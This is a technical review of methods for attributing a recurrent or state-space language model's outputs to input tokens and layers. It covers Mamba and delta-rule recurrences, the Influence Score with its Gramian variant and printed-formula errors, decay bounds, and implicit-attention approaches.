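# Token and Layer Attribution in Recurrent and State-Space Language Models, and How Stable the Scores Are

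## Why is it hard to tell which token a recurrent model used?

A language model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a correction at every position and adds it to the list there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. The software then either takes the most likely token or samples one, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The text generated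 after the user's prompt is called the continuation. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the draw, so higher values make unlikely tokens more frequent.

Attribution gives each input token, or each layer, a number for its part in a model's output. For example, someone might use it to find which tokens of a source document led to a wrong date in a summary. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, attention layers compute a weight at every position for each earlier position. These weights are a doubtful guide to influence, but they offer a starting point because each one corresponds to a particular token. Recurrent layers don't provide such weights. They process the text from left to right and store information from it in a hidden state, a set of numbers whose size stays the same however long the text grows. By the time the model produces an output,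 the earlier tokens no longer exist in that state as separate items.

### The recurrence and the Mamba block

Two equations describe the layers in question:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at position t, h_t the hidden state after that position, and y_t the output. A_t sets how much of the old state survives the step, B_t how the input enters the state, and C_t how the layer reads an output from it. A state-space model is a sequence model whose layers work this way. According to *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), attention has to store the whole context because it compresses none of it, while a recurrent model is efficient to run because its state is finite, but can be only as good as what that state has retained.

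In earlier state-space models, A, B and C were the same for every token. Gu and Dao made all three depend on the current token, which they called selection. The main control is the step size Δ_t, a positive number that the layer computes from its current input. Since A_t = exp(Δ_t A) with A negative, a large Δ_t pushes A_t towards 0 and clears the old state, while a small Δ_t keeps A_t near 1 and makes the layer nearly ignore the token. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number, the recurrence becomes h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on x_t. For example, g_t can be near 0 for a filler such as "um" and near 1 for the first token of a new document.

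A synthetic test in the same paper shows how much selection matters. The model has to copy certain tokens that lie at random positions among irrelevant ones. A layer with fixed parameters reached 18.3% accuracy on its own and 56.4% inside the Mamba block. A layer with selection reached 97.0% on its own and 99.8% inside the block. An attribution method that leaves out selection therefore omits the mechanism that contributed most to accuracy on this task.

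The block itself works in five steps.

1. Linear projections turn the vector at each position into two wider ones; Gu and Dao double the width.
2. One of the two goes through a short convolution, which is a weighted sum over the current position and a few before it, and then through a smooth nonlinearity called SiLU.
3. From the result the layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t. The same result serves as x_t.
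4. The state update runs in each channel (each entry of the vector) on its own, and C_t reads out y_t.
5. The other wide vector, after a SiLU of its own, acts as a gate: the block multiplies y_t by it entry by entry. A last projection restores the original width, and the block adds the outcome to the residual stream.

The recurrence runs separately in each channel, but Δ_t, B_t and C_t depend on all the channels at once, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) point out in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Gu and Dao's models stack only these blocks, but other models add components. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) studies how Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, learns simple random sequences. In the model it describes, a token's embedding passes through a Mamba layer and then an MLP, an ordinary feed-forward network, before reaching the logits.

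Some of the largest open models now use recurrent layers, usually mixed with attention. Kimi (2026) announced K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, as built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which is a recurrent layer despite its name. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduced KDA. K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. K3.1 Pro, of November 2026, keeps the KDA layers but replaces the attention layers with sparse attention, in which a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Raschka's site also lists GLM-5.3-Flash as a hybrid of KDA and attention. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base has 30 Gated DeltaNet layers and 10 attention layers, according to Qwen's model card. The attention weights in a hybrid can be inspected, but in K3 they cover only about a quarter of the layers, and most of the vectors they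 weigh have already passed through recurrent layers.

KDA and Gated DeltaNet differ from Mamba in how they clear the state, a matrix that stores values under keys. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) describes these designs in one notation. Mamba-2 shrinks the whole matrix and adds the new key-value pair. A delta-rule layer also looks up what the state currently returns for the new key and subtracts it before writing. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the previous state by A_t = α_t (I - β_t k_t k_t^T), where α_t is the overall decay, β_t the strength of the edit and k_t the key. With β_t = 1 and a key of length 1, this erases whatever the state held under that key, while anything stored under a perpendicular key only decays. How much of an early token survives thus depends on whether later tokens have similar keys. The paper's own design uses separate gates for erasing and writing.

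### One output, three tokens

To see what an output contains, start from an empty state and write out a few steps:

h_1 = B_1 x_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

The pattern continues, and Ali and colleagues give the general form. Token k reaches output t with the coefficient

C_t A_t A_(t-1) ... A_(k+1) B_k

and y_t is the sum of these coefficients times the inputs x_k. This looks like the missing attention table, and indeed the coefficients fill a lower-triangular matrix that goes by the name of implicit attention. The trouble lies in the middle of the product. In Mamba it equals exp(A (Δ_(k+1) + ... + Δ_t)), and each Δ comes from the token at its own position. Every token after k, up to and including t, has a say in the coefficient of token k.

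For example, suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 1, B and C equal 1 throughout, and A_2 = 0.9. The table shows what each token contributes to y_3 for two values of A_3.

| | A_3 = 0.2 | A_3 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Token 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| y_3 | 1.56 | 3.52 |

Tokens 1 and 2 are the same in both columns, and so is the contribution of token 3, but the output differs by 1.96, all of it in the rows for tokens 1 and 2. In a selective model, token 3 sets A_3. It is therefore unclear whether to attribute the 1.96 to tokens 1 and 2, which supplied the content, or to token 3, which controlled how much of it reached the output.

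Three reasonable procedures give different numbers for token 3 in the left-hand column. Treating A_t, B_t and C_t as constants, known as freezing the parameters, gives +1.00. A derivative that includes selection can be negative. If a small increase in x_3 lowers A_3 by half as much, and the state before token 3 is 2.8, the slope is 1 - 0.5 × 2.8 = -0.40. Deleting token 3 and reading the output after token 2 gives 2.8 instead of 1.56, so the token's presence lowered the output by 1.24. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and here the last two differ from the first even in sign.

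The difficulty is older than Mamba. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the standard recurrent language models before transformers, also multiply content by gates that the input controls, and Gu and Dao show that this kind of gating is a special case of selection. Researchers working on LSTM attribution in the 2010s had to split the credit for each product between the content and the gate. A common approach gave all the credit to the content and none to the gate, which is equivalent to freezing the parameters. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but in the example it hides the fact that token 3 suppressed the other two.

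### The routes by which a token acts

The coefficient above follows a token's content through the state of one layer. Token k also affects the output separately through selection, because it sets A_k, B_k and C_k. A_k rescales everything the state held before token k, which affects all later outputs. B_k controls how strongly the token's own content enters the state. C_k affects only what the layer reads from the state at position k.

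The short convolution mixes nearby tokens before the recurrence, so part of what enters the state at position k+1 comes from token k, and Δ_(k+1) also depends on token k. This blurs any score by a few positions, which matters little for identifying the paragraph an answer rests on but more for identifying the word. The gate does not move information along the sequence, as Gu and Dao stress, but it can still make a score misleading. If the gate at position t is close to 0 in some channel, almost none of what earlier tokens contributed to y_t in that channel reaches the residual stream, yet a score that stops at y_t still counts it.

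Depth also makes it hard to tell which token the model used. After one layer, the vector at position m contains some information from every token up to m, so a second layer at position t can get information about token k from any position from k to t. If two tokens are 100 positions apart, information can travel between them by 101 routes through two layers and 5,151 through three, counting only its position after each layer. Real models have dozens of layers. Token vectors also become more alike in later layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured the average difference between token vectors in a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters and found that it shrank faster with depth than in a transformer of the same size. A score for position 40 in a late layer is therefore only loosely a score for token 40 of the prompt.

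During generation, a prompt token can also affect later output by changing an early token of the continuation, which the model then takes as input when generating the rest.

### How far influence reaches

The most general result on the subject concerns distance. Wang and colleagues measure the influence of an earlier token s on a layer's output at t by |∂y_t/∂x_s|, the size of the change in the output per small change in the input. Their proof separates selection from content. Rearranged in terms of the hidden state, the derivative is

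∂h_t/∂x_s = A_t ... A_(s+1) [ (∂A_s/∂x_s) h_(s-1) + ∂(B_s x_s)/∂x_s ]

The term with h_(s-1) is the effect of token s on what the state already held, and the other term is the effect of what the token added to the state. In the three-token example they were -1.40 and 1. Both terms are multiplied by the same product of A's, which shrinks with each step when every factor is below 1. This gives the theorem that the influence is at most K exp(-κ(t-s)), where K is a constant, κ = log(1/A_max), and A_max is the largest entry in any A_t.

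The theorem requires bounded inputs, parameters that vary smoothly with the input and depend only on the current token, and diagonal transition matrices A_t whose diagonal entries lie strictly between 0 and 1. Mamba's recurrence satisfies these conditions. The convolution in the actual Mamba block makes the parameters depend on nearby earlier tokens as well, but Wang and colleagues argue that it spans too few tokens to matter and that the gate changes the bound only by a constant factor.

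The practical effect of an upper bound of this form depends heavily on A_max. After 100 tokens, the exponential factor is about 0.00003 if A_max = 0.9 and 0.90 if A_max = 0.999. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall what had followed a given token earlier in the sequence, and it still answered perfectly at a length of about a million tokens. This is consistent with the theorem because selection can keep A_t extremely close to 1 over filler tokens. The bound also doesn't rank individual tokens. Wang and colleagues' remark that nearer tokens always get more "attention" holds for the product of A's alone, but it can fail once B, C and the inputs are included. In the left-hand column above, token 1 contributes 0.36 and the nearer token 2 only 0.20.

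The measurements therefore matter more than the theorem to anyone working with a trained model. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of influence against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found a roughly straight decline, consistent with exponential decay. The decline was present before training and throughout it, which suggests that it comes at least partly from the architecture, and not just from nearby words mattering most in ordinary text.

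Wang and colleagues then compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, at about 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In Pythia, tokens at the beginning and end of the text had the most influence on the last output, and those in the middle had the least. In Mamba, the most influential tokens clustered just before the output. Over the nearest 128 tokens, the ratio of a token's influence in Mamba to its influence in Pythia fell exponentially with distance. Gu and Dao report training their Mamba models with Pythia's tokeniser and data, so if Wang and colleagues used those public models, differences in training text are unlikely to explain the contrast.

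Derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes, but two of the experiments show the same pattern with actual changes to the input. In a retrieval test, Wang and colleagues hid a false statement in a long document, such as that the capital of France is Madrid, and asked about it. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a transformer, stayed about level wherever the statement was placed, while Mamba-Codestral-7B was more accurate when the statement was near the end of the document than when it was near the beginning. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in more than their layers (Codestral is a code model).

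The other experiment had tighter controls. The team trained small three-layer models to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, feeding in each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels. They then replaced 32 pixels with noise.

| Model | Intact | First 32 pixels replaced | Last 32 pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.126 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.150 |
| H3 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.569 |
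| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.447 | 0.535 |

Mamba's accuracy depended almost entirely on the last row of pixels and hardly at all on the first. A middle row had an intermediate effect, lowering accuracy to 0.515, as the decay result would predict. The transformer depended more on the first row than the last. The strength of the effect varies considerably among state-space models: H3, an earlier design, lost only 13% of its accuracy in a test where Mamba lost 81%. The direction of the effect probably carries over to language, but its size may not, because these experiments used tiny models that processed pixels and made the classification at the very end of the sequence.

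The strongest evidence that the decay affects behaviour comes from removing it in part of the state. Wang and colleagues deliberately broke the theorem's assumption by fixing one entry of A_t at exactly 1, which gives each channel one number in its state that never decays. This raised accuracy from 36.00% to 56.39% in a two-layer Mamba recalling values from a list of 256 key-value pairs.

The theorem does not cover delta-rule layers, because their A_t is not diagonal. Part of the result still holds for Gated DeltaNet. With keys of length 1 and β_t between 0 and 1, the erase step can never enlarge the state, so a token's influence must still decay with distance if α_t stays below some fixed value less than 1. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues include 1 in the range of α_t, and at 1 a token's influence need not fade with distance and can persist until a later token with a similar key removes it.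 The large current hybrids use layers of this kind as well as attention, so the Mamba curves can't be assumed to apply to them without new measurements.

### What a score is a score of

All these measurements concern a layer's output, but most people who ask about attribution want to know about a word. The quantity a score explains is called the attribution target. It can be one token's logit, the log-probability of a whole response, or the output of one layer, and the choice can change the answer. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) show this for transformers in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, with the prompt "Amanda was respected by some". The model continues with "waitresses" rather than "waitress" because "some" calls for a plural, but it chooses a word for a person rather than "pictures" because of "respected". The credited token changes with the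 comparison, even though the prompt and model stay the same. Scores on layer outputs, such as the Influence Score, which sums a token's effects over a layer's own and later positions, make no such comparison, so they cannot by themselves explain why the model chose one word over another.

Faithfulness is how closely a score matches what happens to the target when the token or layer changes. Feng and colleagues test it by intervention, on short prompts that each come with a correct and an incorrect next word. In one version, they blank out the whole prompt and restore tokens in steps of 20%, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the scores are good, the correct word returns early. In the other, they start from the full prompt and remove the highest-scoring tokens first. If the scores are good, the preference for the correct word collapses early. Recurrent layers complicate these tests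 because the blank that replaces a token is itself a token, with its own effect on A_t. In the example, replacing token 3 with a blank that has x_3 = 0 and A_3 = 0.5 gives an output of 1.4, whereas deleting it gave 2.8.

A score is stable if it changes little under changes that should not matter to it, such as a rerun or a harmless rewording. A stable score can still be wrong. For example, a method that gives every token in an n-token prompt the score 1/n is perfectly stable but useless. An accurate score can also change a lot after an edit that looks small. If an edit to token 3 moves A_3 from 0.2 to 0.9, the contribution of token 1 goes from 0.36 to 1.62, and a score that tracks that contribution has to change with it.

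Recency makes the two properties easy to confuse. Suppose a score ignores the words and assigns each token 0.9 raised to the power of its distance from the output. Rewording the prompt without changing its length would leave every token's score the same. In a Mamba layer, this method would probably also do passably on a deletion test, since the nearest tokens tend to matter most there. But it would fail on prompts where the decisive token is far back, which are exactly the ones where someone needs an attribution.

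## How can influence be computed from the state transitions?

The coefficient C_t A_t ... A_(k+1) B_k from the unrolled recurrence gives one number for every pair of positions, or 500,500 numbers in each channel of each layer for a text of 1,000 tokens. The Influence Score reduces these to one number per token by summing the sizes of the token's effects on the layer's outputs from its own position onwards. Mabrok and Zafari introduced the score in *X-VMAMBA* (November 2025) for image models, which read a picture as a sequence of patches. The same month, they adapted it for language models and ran it on three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

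### The control theory behind the score

Controllability describes whether a system can be steered by choosing its inputs. In Kalman's definition, as stated in *Reciprocal relationship between detectability and observability in a non-uniform setting* (2025), a state is controllable at a given time if some input brings it to zero by a later time. Observability means that the outputs alone are enough to work out what the state was.

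A quantity called the Gramian turns these yes-or-no properties into amounts. Take a state that is a single number, h_t = a h_(t-1) + b x_t, with a and b fixed. One unit of input moves the state by b at once, and ab, a²b and so on remain of it at later steps. The controllability Gramian adds the squares:

W = b² + a²b² + a⁴b² + ... = b² / (1 - a²)

With b = 1, W is 5.26 for a = 0.9 and 1.04 for a = 0.2. Moving the state from 0 to 1 takes an input energy (the sum of squared inputs) of at least 1/W, which is 0.19 for a = 0.9 and 0.96 for a = 0.2. A state that decays slowly is easier to move because inputs accumulate in it. When the state has several entries, W is a matrix. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) describes it as capturing how much energy from the input reaches each part of the state, and the observability Gramian as capturing how much each part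 contributes to the outputs.

Mabrok and Zafari apply the ingredients of this theory to individual tokens. B_k measures how strongly token k moves the state, the product of the later A's measures how much of that movement survives, and C_t measures how visible it is in the output. The theorems don't carry over, because controllability is a property of a system under all the inputs it might receive, and a selective layer's A's, B's and C's change with its input. Bhattacharya (2026) makes a similar point about pruning in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*: the classical error bounds hold for systems with fixed parameters, whereas a Mamba layer's parameters change from token to token.

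### Why the score adds up all the outputs

Mabrok and Zafari first measured only a token's effect on the final state. The resulting heatmaps were brightest in the corners of the image, where the model's four scans over the patches start and end. They concluded the pattern was an artefact of the method. The classifier averages the outputs at all positions before choosing a class, so it never uses the final state. They therefore replaced the final state with the sum over all outputs, which they say solves the recency bias.

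This reasoning suits an image classifier, but it is weaker for a language model, which predicts the next token from the last position alone. In the last layer, the outputs at earlier positions have no effect on that prediction. In lower layers, they affect it only through the layers above. Some of the recency is also real, as Wang and colleagues' pixel experiment showed.

The sum itself also adds a bias toward early tokens, because more outputs follow them. Suppose a layer has A_t = 0.9 and B_t = C_t = 1 throughout a text of 100 tokens. The first token scores 10.0 and the last scores 1.0, although their effects on the final output are 0.00003 and 1, respectively.

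### The backward recurrence

Written out from the recurrence, the score of token k in a text of L tokens is

S_k = |C_k B_k| + |C_(k+1) A_(k+1) B_k| + ... + |C_L A_L ... A_(k+1) B_k|

Mabrok and Zafari call the first term direct influence and the rest propagated influence. Each term is the size of a Jacobian, the derivative of one output with respect to x_k, computed with A_t, B_t and C_t held fixed.

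Calculating every term separately would be slow, but neighbouring tokens share most of the work. Whatever token 1 leaves in the state after position 2 goes through the same later decays and readouts as the content of token 2. The calculation can therefore run from right to left and reuse its results. For a state with one entry and positive values, let R_k be the total that all outputs from position k onwards read per unit of state at k. Then

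R_L = C_L

R_k = C_k + A_(k+1) R_(k+1)

S_k = R_k B_k

In the three-token example, with A_2 = 0.9, A_3 = 0.2 and every B and C equal to 1:

- R_3 = 1, so token 3 scores 1.00.
- R_2 = 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.20, so token 2 scores 1.20.
- R_1 = 1 + 0.9 × 1.20 = 2.08, so token 1 scores 2.08.

Token 3 contributed most to y_3, but token 1 has the highest score because it also affected y_1 and y_2, which the score counts as much as y_3.

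For a real layer of a language model, the procedure has four steps.

1. While the model reads the text, the software captures the layer's input and recomputes Δ_t, A_t, B_t and C_t from the layer's own weights.
2. It replaces every entry of A_t, B_t and C_t with its absolute value.
3. It works backwards from the last token, keeping a separate running total for each entry of the state.
4. It adds the results over the state entries and averages them over the channels.

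The vision version repeats the backward calculation for each of the four scan directions and averages the four maps.

Mabrok and Zafari argue for the Influence Score because it reads the model's own parameters, needs no tuning or change to the architecture, and takes one forward pass, with compute that grows in proportion to the length of the text. The advantage over deletion is large because deleting tokens one at a time takes a separate pass for each token, but the advantage over gradients is smaller. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, timed several methods on the image model VMamba-T. A forward pass took 12 milliseconds, the simplest gradient method took 27, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over 30 versions of the input, took 191. The Influence Score also needs a forward pass, so it can save at most slightly more than half the time of the simplest gradient method.

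They also claim that the score is "faithful by construction", but their experiments do not establish this. They computed heatmaps for a classifier called MedMamba on mammograms, skin lesions and blood cells. The maps became more concentrated over the first three layers and increasingly covered regions that clinicians examine, such as the borders of lesions. This is encouraging, but none of the experiments altered a high-scoring patch to see whether the diagnosis changed.

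### The Gramian variant

Mabrok and Zafari also propose a faster version that needs no backward pass. For each entry of the state it computes

C_k² B_k² / (1 - A_k²)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. It then adds these values over the state entries and averages over the channels. The factor B_k² / (1 - A_k²) is the Gramian from the one-number example, and C_k² brings in observability. The formula requires A_k to be diagonal, so that each entry of the state evolves on its own. Otherwise the Gramian has to come from the Lyapunov equation, a matrix equation that is costlier to solve. Mabrok and Zafari used the Jacobian version in their experiments because it does not need this assumption.

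Mamba's A_t is diagonal, so it meets that condition. The formula still fails because it treats the layer as if A, B and C kept their values at token k forever. A_k determines how much older content remains in the state after token k, while A_(k+1) and the factors after it determine how much of token k's own content remains.

In the example, token 2 gets 1 / (1 - 0.81) = 5.26 and token 3 gets 1 / (1 - 0.04) = 1.04. Token 2 scores five times as high because A_2 is 0.9, even though A_3 = 0.2 removes most of token 2's content one step later. Token 1's score depends on A_1, which has no effect on any output here because the state was empty when token 1 arrived.

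Researchers who compress Mamba-2 models avoid the closed formula. According to *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026), neither Gramian has a closed form in a trained selective model. The paper estimates both by running the model on four sequences of 1,024 tokens and averaging products of the observed B_t's and C_t's. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) measures controllability by how much the hidden state varies over sample text. It measures observability from the current step only, which avoids a backward pass over all future steps. Both methods use their estimates to decide which entries of the state a model can do without. The estimates average over many tokens, so they can't replace the Gramian variant as a score for one token.

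### A missing factor in the printed formula

Mabrok and Zafari's printed formula gives the propagated term for output j as C_j A_(j-1) ... A_(k+1) B_k, which omits the factor A_j. The layer computes y_j from the state after applying the decay at position j, so the product should include A_j. Their printed algorithms for images and language omit the same factor.

| | Effect of one unit of input on y_3 | Influence Score from the recurrence | Score from the printed algorithm |
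|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.18 | 2.08 | 2.90 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Token 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The likely cause is that the printed score mixes two conventions. The derivation in *X-VMAMBA* starts from a recurrence in which the state at step k+1 equals A_k times the state at step k plus B_k times the input at step k. An input therefore reaches the state one step late, so the product correctly ends at A_(j-1), but token k cannot affect y_k and the direct term should be zero. The printed score uses this delayed convention for its propagated terms and the usual one for its direct term. As a result, a token counts at full strength at its own position and again, with no decay, at the next. Kakati and Puhan's backward recursion for the same kind of layer has the factor in the expected place, with A_(t+1) multiplying whatever comes back from h_(t+1).

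The relative error depends on how fast the layer's state decays. In a long text with constant A and B = C = 1, an early token should score 1 / (1 - A), but the printed algorithm adds 1 to this. The score is therefore 11 instead of 10 at A = 0.9, an excess of 10%, and 2.25 instead of 1.25 at A = 0.2, an excess of 80%. The error can also reverse a ranking. With A_2 = 0.1 and A_3 = 0.9, the recurrence gives 1.19 for token 1 and 1.90 for token 2, while the printed algorithm gives 2.10 and 2.00. If a token clears the state, so that A_j = 0, the printed algorithm still assigns earlier tokens influence on y_j, even though none of their content remains in the state.

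The language version appears to have another discrepancy. In Mamba, the B_t of the recurrence is the step size Δ_t times a raw vector that the layer computes from the token, as Bhattacharya's equations show. The printed pseudocode uses the raw vector without multiplying it by Δ_t. Suppose a filler word has Δ = 0.01, a content word has Δ = 1, and their raw vectors are equal. Per unit of input, the layer writes a hundredth as much into the state for the filler word as for the content word, but the algorithm gives both words the same B.

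The raw vector largely determines which state entries a token writes to. Bhattacharya measured how much the set of entries that a layer relies on changes from one text to another. On his scale, 1 means that a fixed set works as well as one chosen for each text, and lower values mean more change. In the layers of Mamba-130M where the effect was concentrated, the median was 0.70. Fixing the raw vector at its average raised the median to 0.96, while fixing Δ_t raised it only to 0.72. But a token score also has to include Δ_t, which is common to all entries in a channel and determines how much the token writes to them.

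Working code may differ from the pseudocode. Mabrok and Zafari promised to release their code on publication, and Kakati and Puhan cite a 2026 journal article by Mabrok and Zafari on the same kind of analysis. The three-token example is a quick test for any implementation, because a correct one returns 2.08, 1.20 and 1.00. To restore the missing factor, the running total must be A_(k+1) × (C_(k+1) + P) instead of C_(k+1) + A_(k+1) × P, where P is the previous total. If the language experiments used the algorithm as printed, their averages for layers, temperatures and prompt types contain both errors.

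### Effects that cancel

Even with the correct product of A's, the formula and the two algorithms compute different things when effects have opposite signs. The table gives the propagated part of the score in two such cases. In the first, token k raises one later output by 1 and lowers another by 1. In the second, it affects a single later output through two entries of the state, one adding 1 and the other subtracting 1.

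| Effects of token k | Formula | Vision algorithm | Language algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on one output, -1 on another | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 and -1 on the same output | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The vision algorithm accumulates signed values and takes the absolute value once, at the end. The language algorithm takes absolute values at the start. The formula adds the signed state entries for each output, takes the absolute value of each sum, and then adds those absolute values. Its result is always at least as large as the vision algorithm's and no larger than the language algorithm's.

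Which of these is better depends on how the model uses the outputs. If an image classifier averages them, the average doesn't change in the first case, so 0 is the right score. In a language model, later layers can use the two outputs separately, so 2 is defensible. In the second case no output changes, so 2 is wrong for both kinds of model.

The disagreement also affects the claim that computation grows linearly with sequence length. When the state has several entries, the formula requires a separate size for every pair of positions, because sizes can't be merged into a running total the way signed numbers can. Computing it therefore takes time that grows with the square of the length. Each algorithm runs in linear time because it computes a different quantity. All three give the same result when the state has a single entry and nothing is negative, as in the worked example, but the Mamba-1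 language models in Bhattacharya's study have 16 entries per channel.

The problem is worse for delta-rule layers. The Jacobian formula does not need a diagonal A, as Mabrok and Zafari say, so it should work for Gated DeltaNet and similar layers, but the version with absolute values does not. For example, in a delta-rule layer with no overall decay, full edit strength and a key of length 1 with two equal entries, A_t has 0.5 on the diagonal and -0.5 elsewhere. Multiplying by A_t erases whatever the state held under that key. Taking absolute values makes all four entries 0.5, which lets the same content pass through unchanged, so the algorithm would assign full influence to a token that the layer had just erased.

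### What the score leaves out

The score does not depend directly on the value of the input. In the example, token 1 has x_1 = 2 and contributes 0.36 to y_3. If x_1 were 4 and the parameters stayed the same, it would contribute 0.72, but its score would still be 2.08. A token whose input is 0 in a channel adds nothing to that channel's state but can still score highly. This is the usual difference between a derivative, which measures sensitivity, and a contribution, which multiplies the derivative by the input.

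Several parts of the Mamba block are missing as well. Bhattacharya gives the output of a channel as the gate times (C_t h_t + D x_t), where D is a fixed weight that lets the input bypass the state. Mabrok and Zafari drop D because they say it is commonly negligible or zero, but Kakati and Puhan's results on VMamba-T suggest that the bypass can matter. Attribution maps that followed the content of x_t only through the state had a rank correlation of 0.716 with the complete map, and maps that followed it only through the bypass had one of 0.753, so the bypass alone reproduced the complete map about as well as the state did. VMamba-T is an image model with one state entry per channel and no output gate, so the balance may be different in language models.

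The score also leaves out the gate and the output projection. The projection mixes the channels with positive and negative weights, so large effects in separate channels may cancel in the residual stream. Averaging the effect sizes over channels does not show this cancellation.

Even exact measurements of single layers do not add up across layers, because a change in one layer alters the inputs of all the layers above it. Bhattacharya's method splits a channel's output into signed contributions from each entry of the state, including the gate, and uses them to predict the error that removing any set of entries would cause in that layer's output. Over 4,464 tests, the predictions matched the measured errors with a median deviation of about one part in a million. Bhattacharya still had to measure the effect on the model's predictions separately. The Influence Score is a rougher measurement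 of one layer, and it also attributes only that layer's outputs.

Finally, the score omits selection because it holds A_t, B_t and C_t fixed. In the three-token example, this omission reversed the sign of token 3's effect. To estimate the size of selection effects in VMamba-T, Kakati and Puhan took the difference in the class logit between an image and a reference, such as random noise, and divided it among the model's mechanisms. The share assigned to the recurrent layer's content was positive in all 14 blocks, and the share assigned to selection was negative in nine.

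The share that this division gives to selection doesn't predict what an intervention would do. When Kakati and Puhan reset selection to its reference values in one block at a time, the change in the logit had a rank correlation of only -0.09 with that share. The shares do show that a frozen-parameter score leaves out a sizeable part of the calculation, often with the opposite sign.

The score measures potential influence within one layer, meaning how far a small change at one position could spread through the layer's state if the parameters stayed fixed and no effects cancelled. The algorithm doesn't alter any input or take the gradient of a logit or any other model output, although the account of the language experiments also describes the score as the product of feature perturbation and gradient attribution. The score can help answer questions about the layer itself, such as how long it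 retains information from a given point in the text. Finding which tokens led the model to produce a particular word requires a method that starts from that word's logit.

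## How can one output be traced back to its input tokens?

Two kinds of method trace an output back to the tokens before it. One writes each layer's output as a sum with one term per token. The other starts from the number to be explained, such as a word's logit, and passes it back through the layers to the tokens. Most methods of either kind hold A_t, B_t and C_t fixed, so they produce the same scores within a single recurrence. They differ in how they treat the rest of the block and how they combine layers. DeltaTrace, a method from October 2026, lets the gates change and credits tokens for changing them.

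### Implicit attention

The coefficient of token k in output t is M_(t,k) = C_t A_t ... A_(k+1) B_k, the entry in row t and column k of the implicit attention matrix. In the three-token example, with A_2 = 0.9, A_3 = 0.2 and every B and C equal to 1, the matrix is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1 |

Ali and colleagues compare each entry with a transformer's attention weight. C_t corresponds to the query because it depends on the token at output position t, and B_k corresponds to the key because it depends on the token at input position k. The product of the A's between them has no counterpart in ordinary attention. A transformer also applies a softmax to each row, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Mamba does not, so a row can contain negative entries and have any sum, such as 1.38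 for the last row above.

Mamba has one such matrix for every channel of every layer, which is too many to inspect easily. A model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 2,048 channels, so a single text produces 98,304 matrices. Ali and colleagues combine them with attention rollout, a procedure developed for transformers. They average the matrices over the channels of each layer, add the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiply the results across layers. In a language model, the last position's row in the final matrix gives one number per token.

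This method is simple but crude. Averaging across channels lets positive and negative coefficients cancel, even if later layers would not have combined those channels. The identity matrix gives the residual stream the same weight in every layer, regardless of the size of the layer's update. The scores also don't depend on the attribution target, so a token gets the same score for the model's preference for "Paris" as for its rejection of "Madrid". A variant called Mamba-Attribution fixes this last problem by multiplying each layer's averaged matrix by the gradient of the chosen target with respect to the block's output. It keeps only the positive values, so a token that counted against the output can't get a negative score.

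### Adding the gate and the convolution

The matrix M covers only the recurrence. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend it to most of the Mamba block by writing the other steps as matrices too:

H = G M S K

From right to left, K is the short convolution, S is the SiLU after it, M is the recurrence and G is the output gate. The convolution is already linear, so K contains shifted copies of its filter. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, a number between 0 and 1. S is a diagonal matrix of those sigmoid values, and G is a diagonal matrix of the gate's values. The values in S and G depend on the text, but they are fixed once the model has read it.

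The convolution can change the scores substantially. If its filter puts a weight of 0.8 on the current token and 0.2 on the previous one, and we ignore S, token 2 reaches y_3 through both its own position and position 3. Its coefficient rises from 0.20 to 0.2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.36, while token 3's falls from 1 to 0.8. A gate of 0.5 at position 3 would then halve every coefficient in the row.

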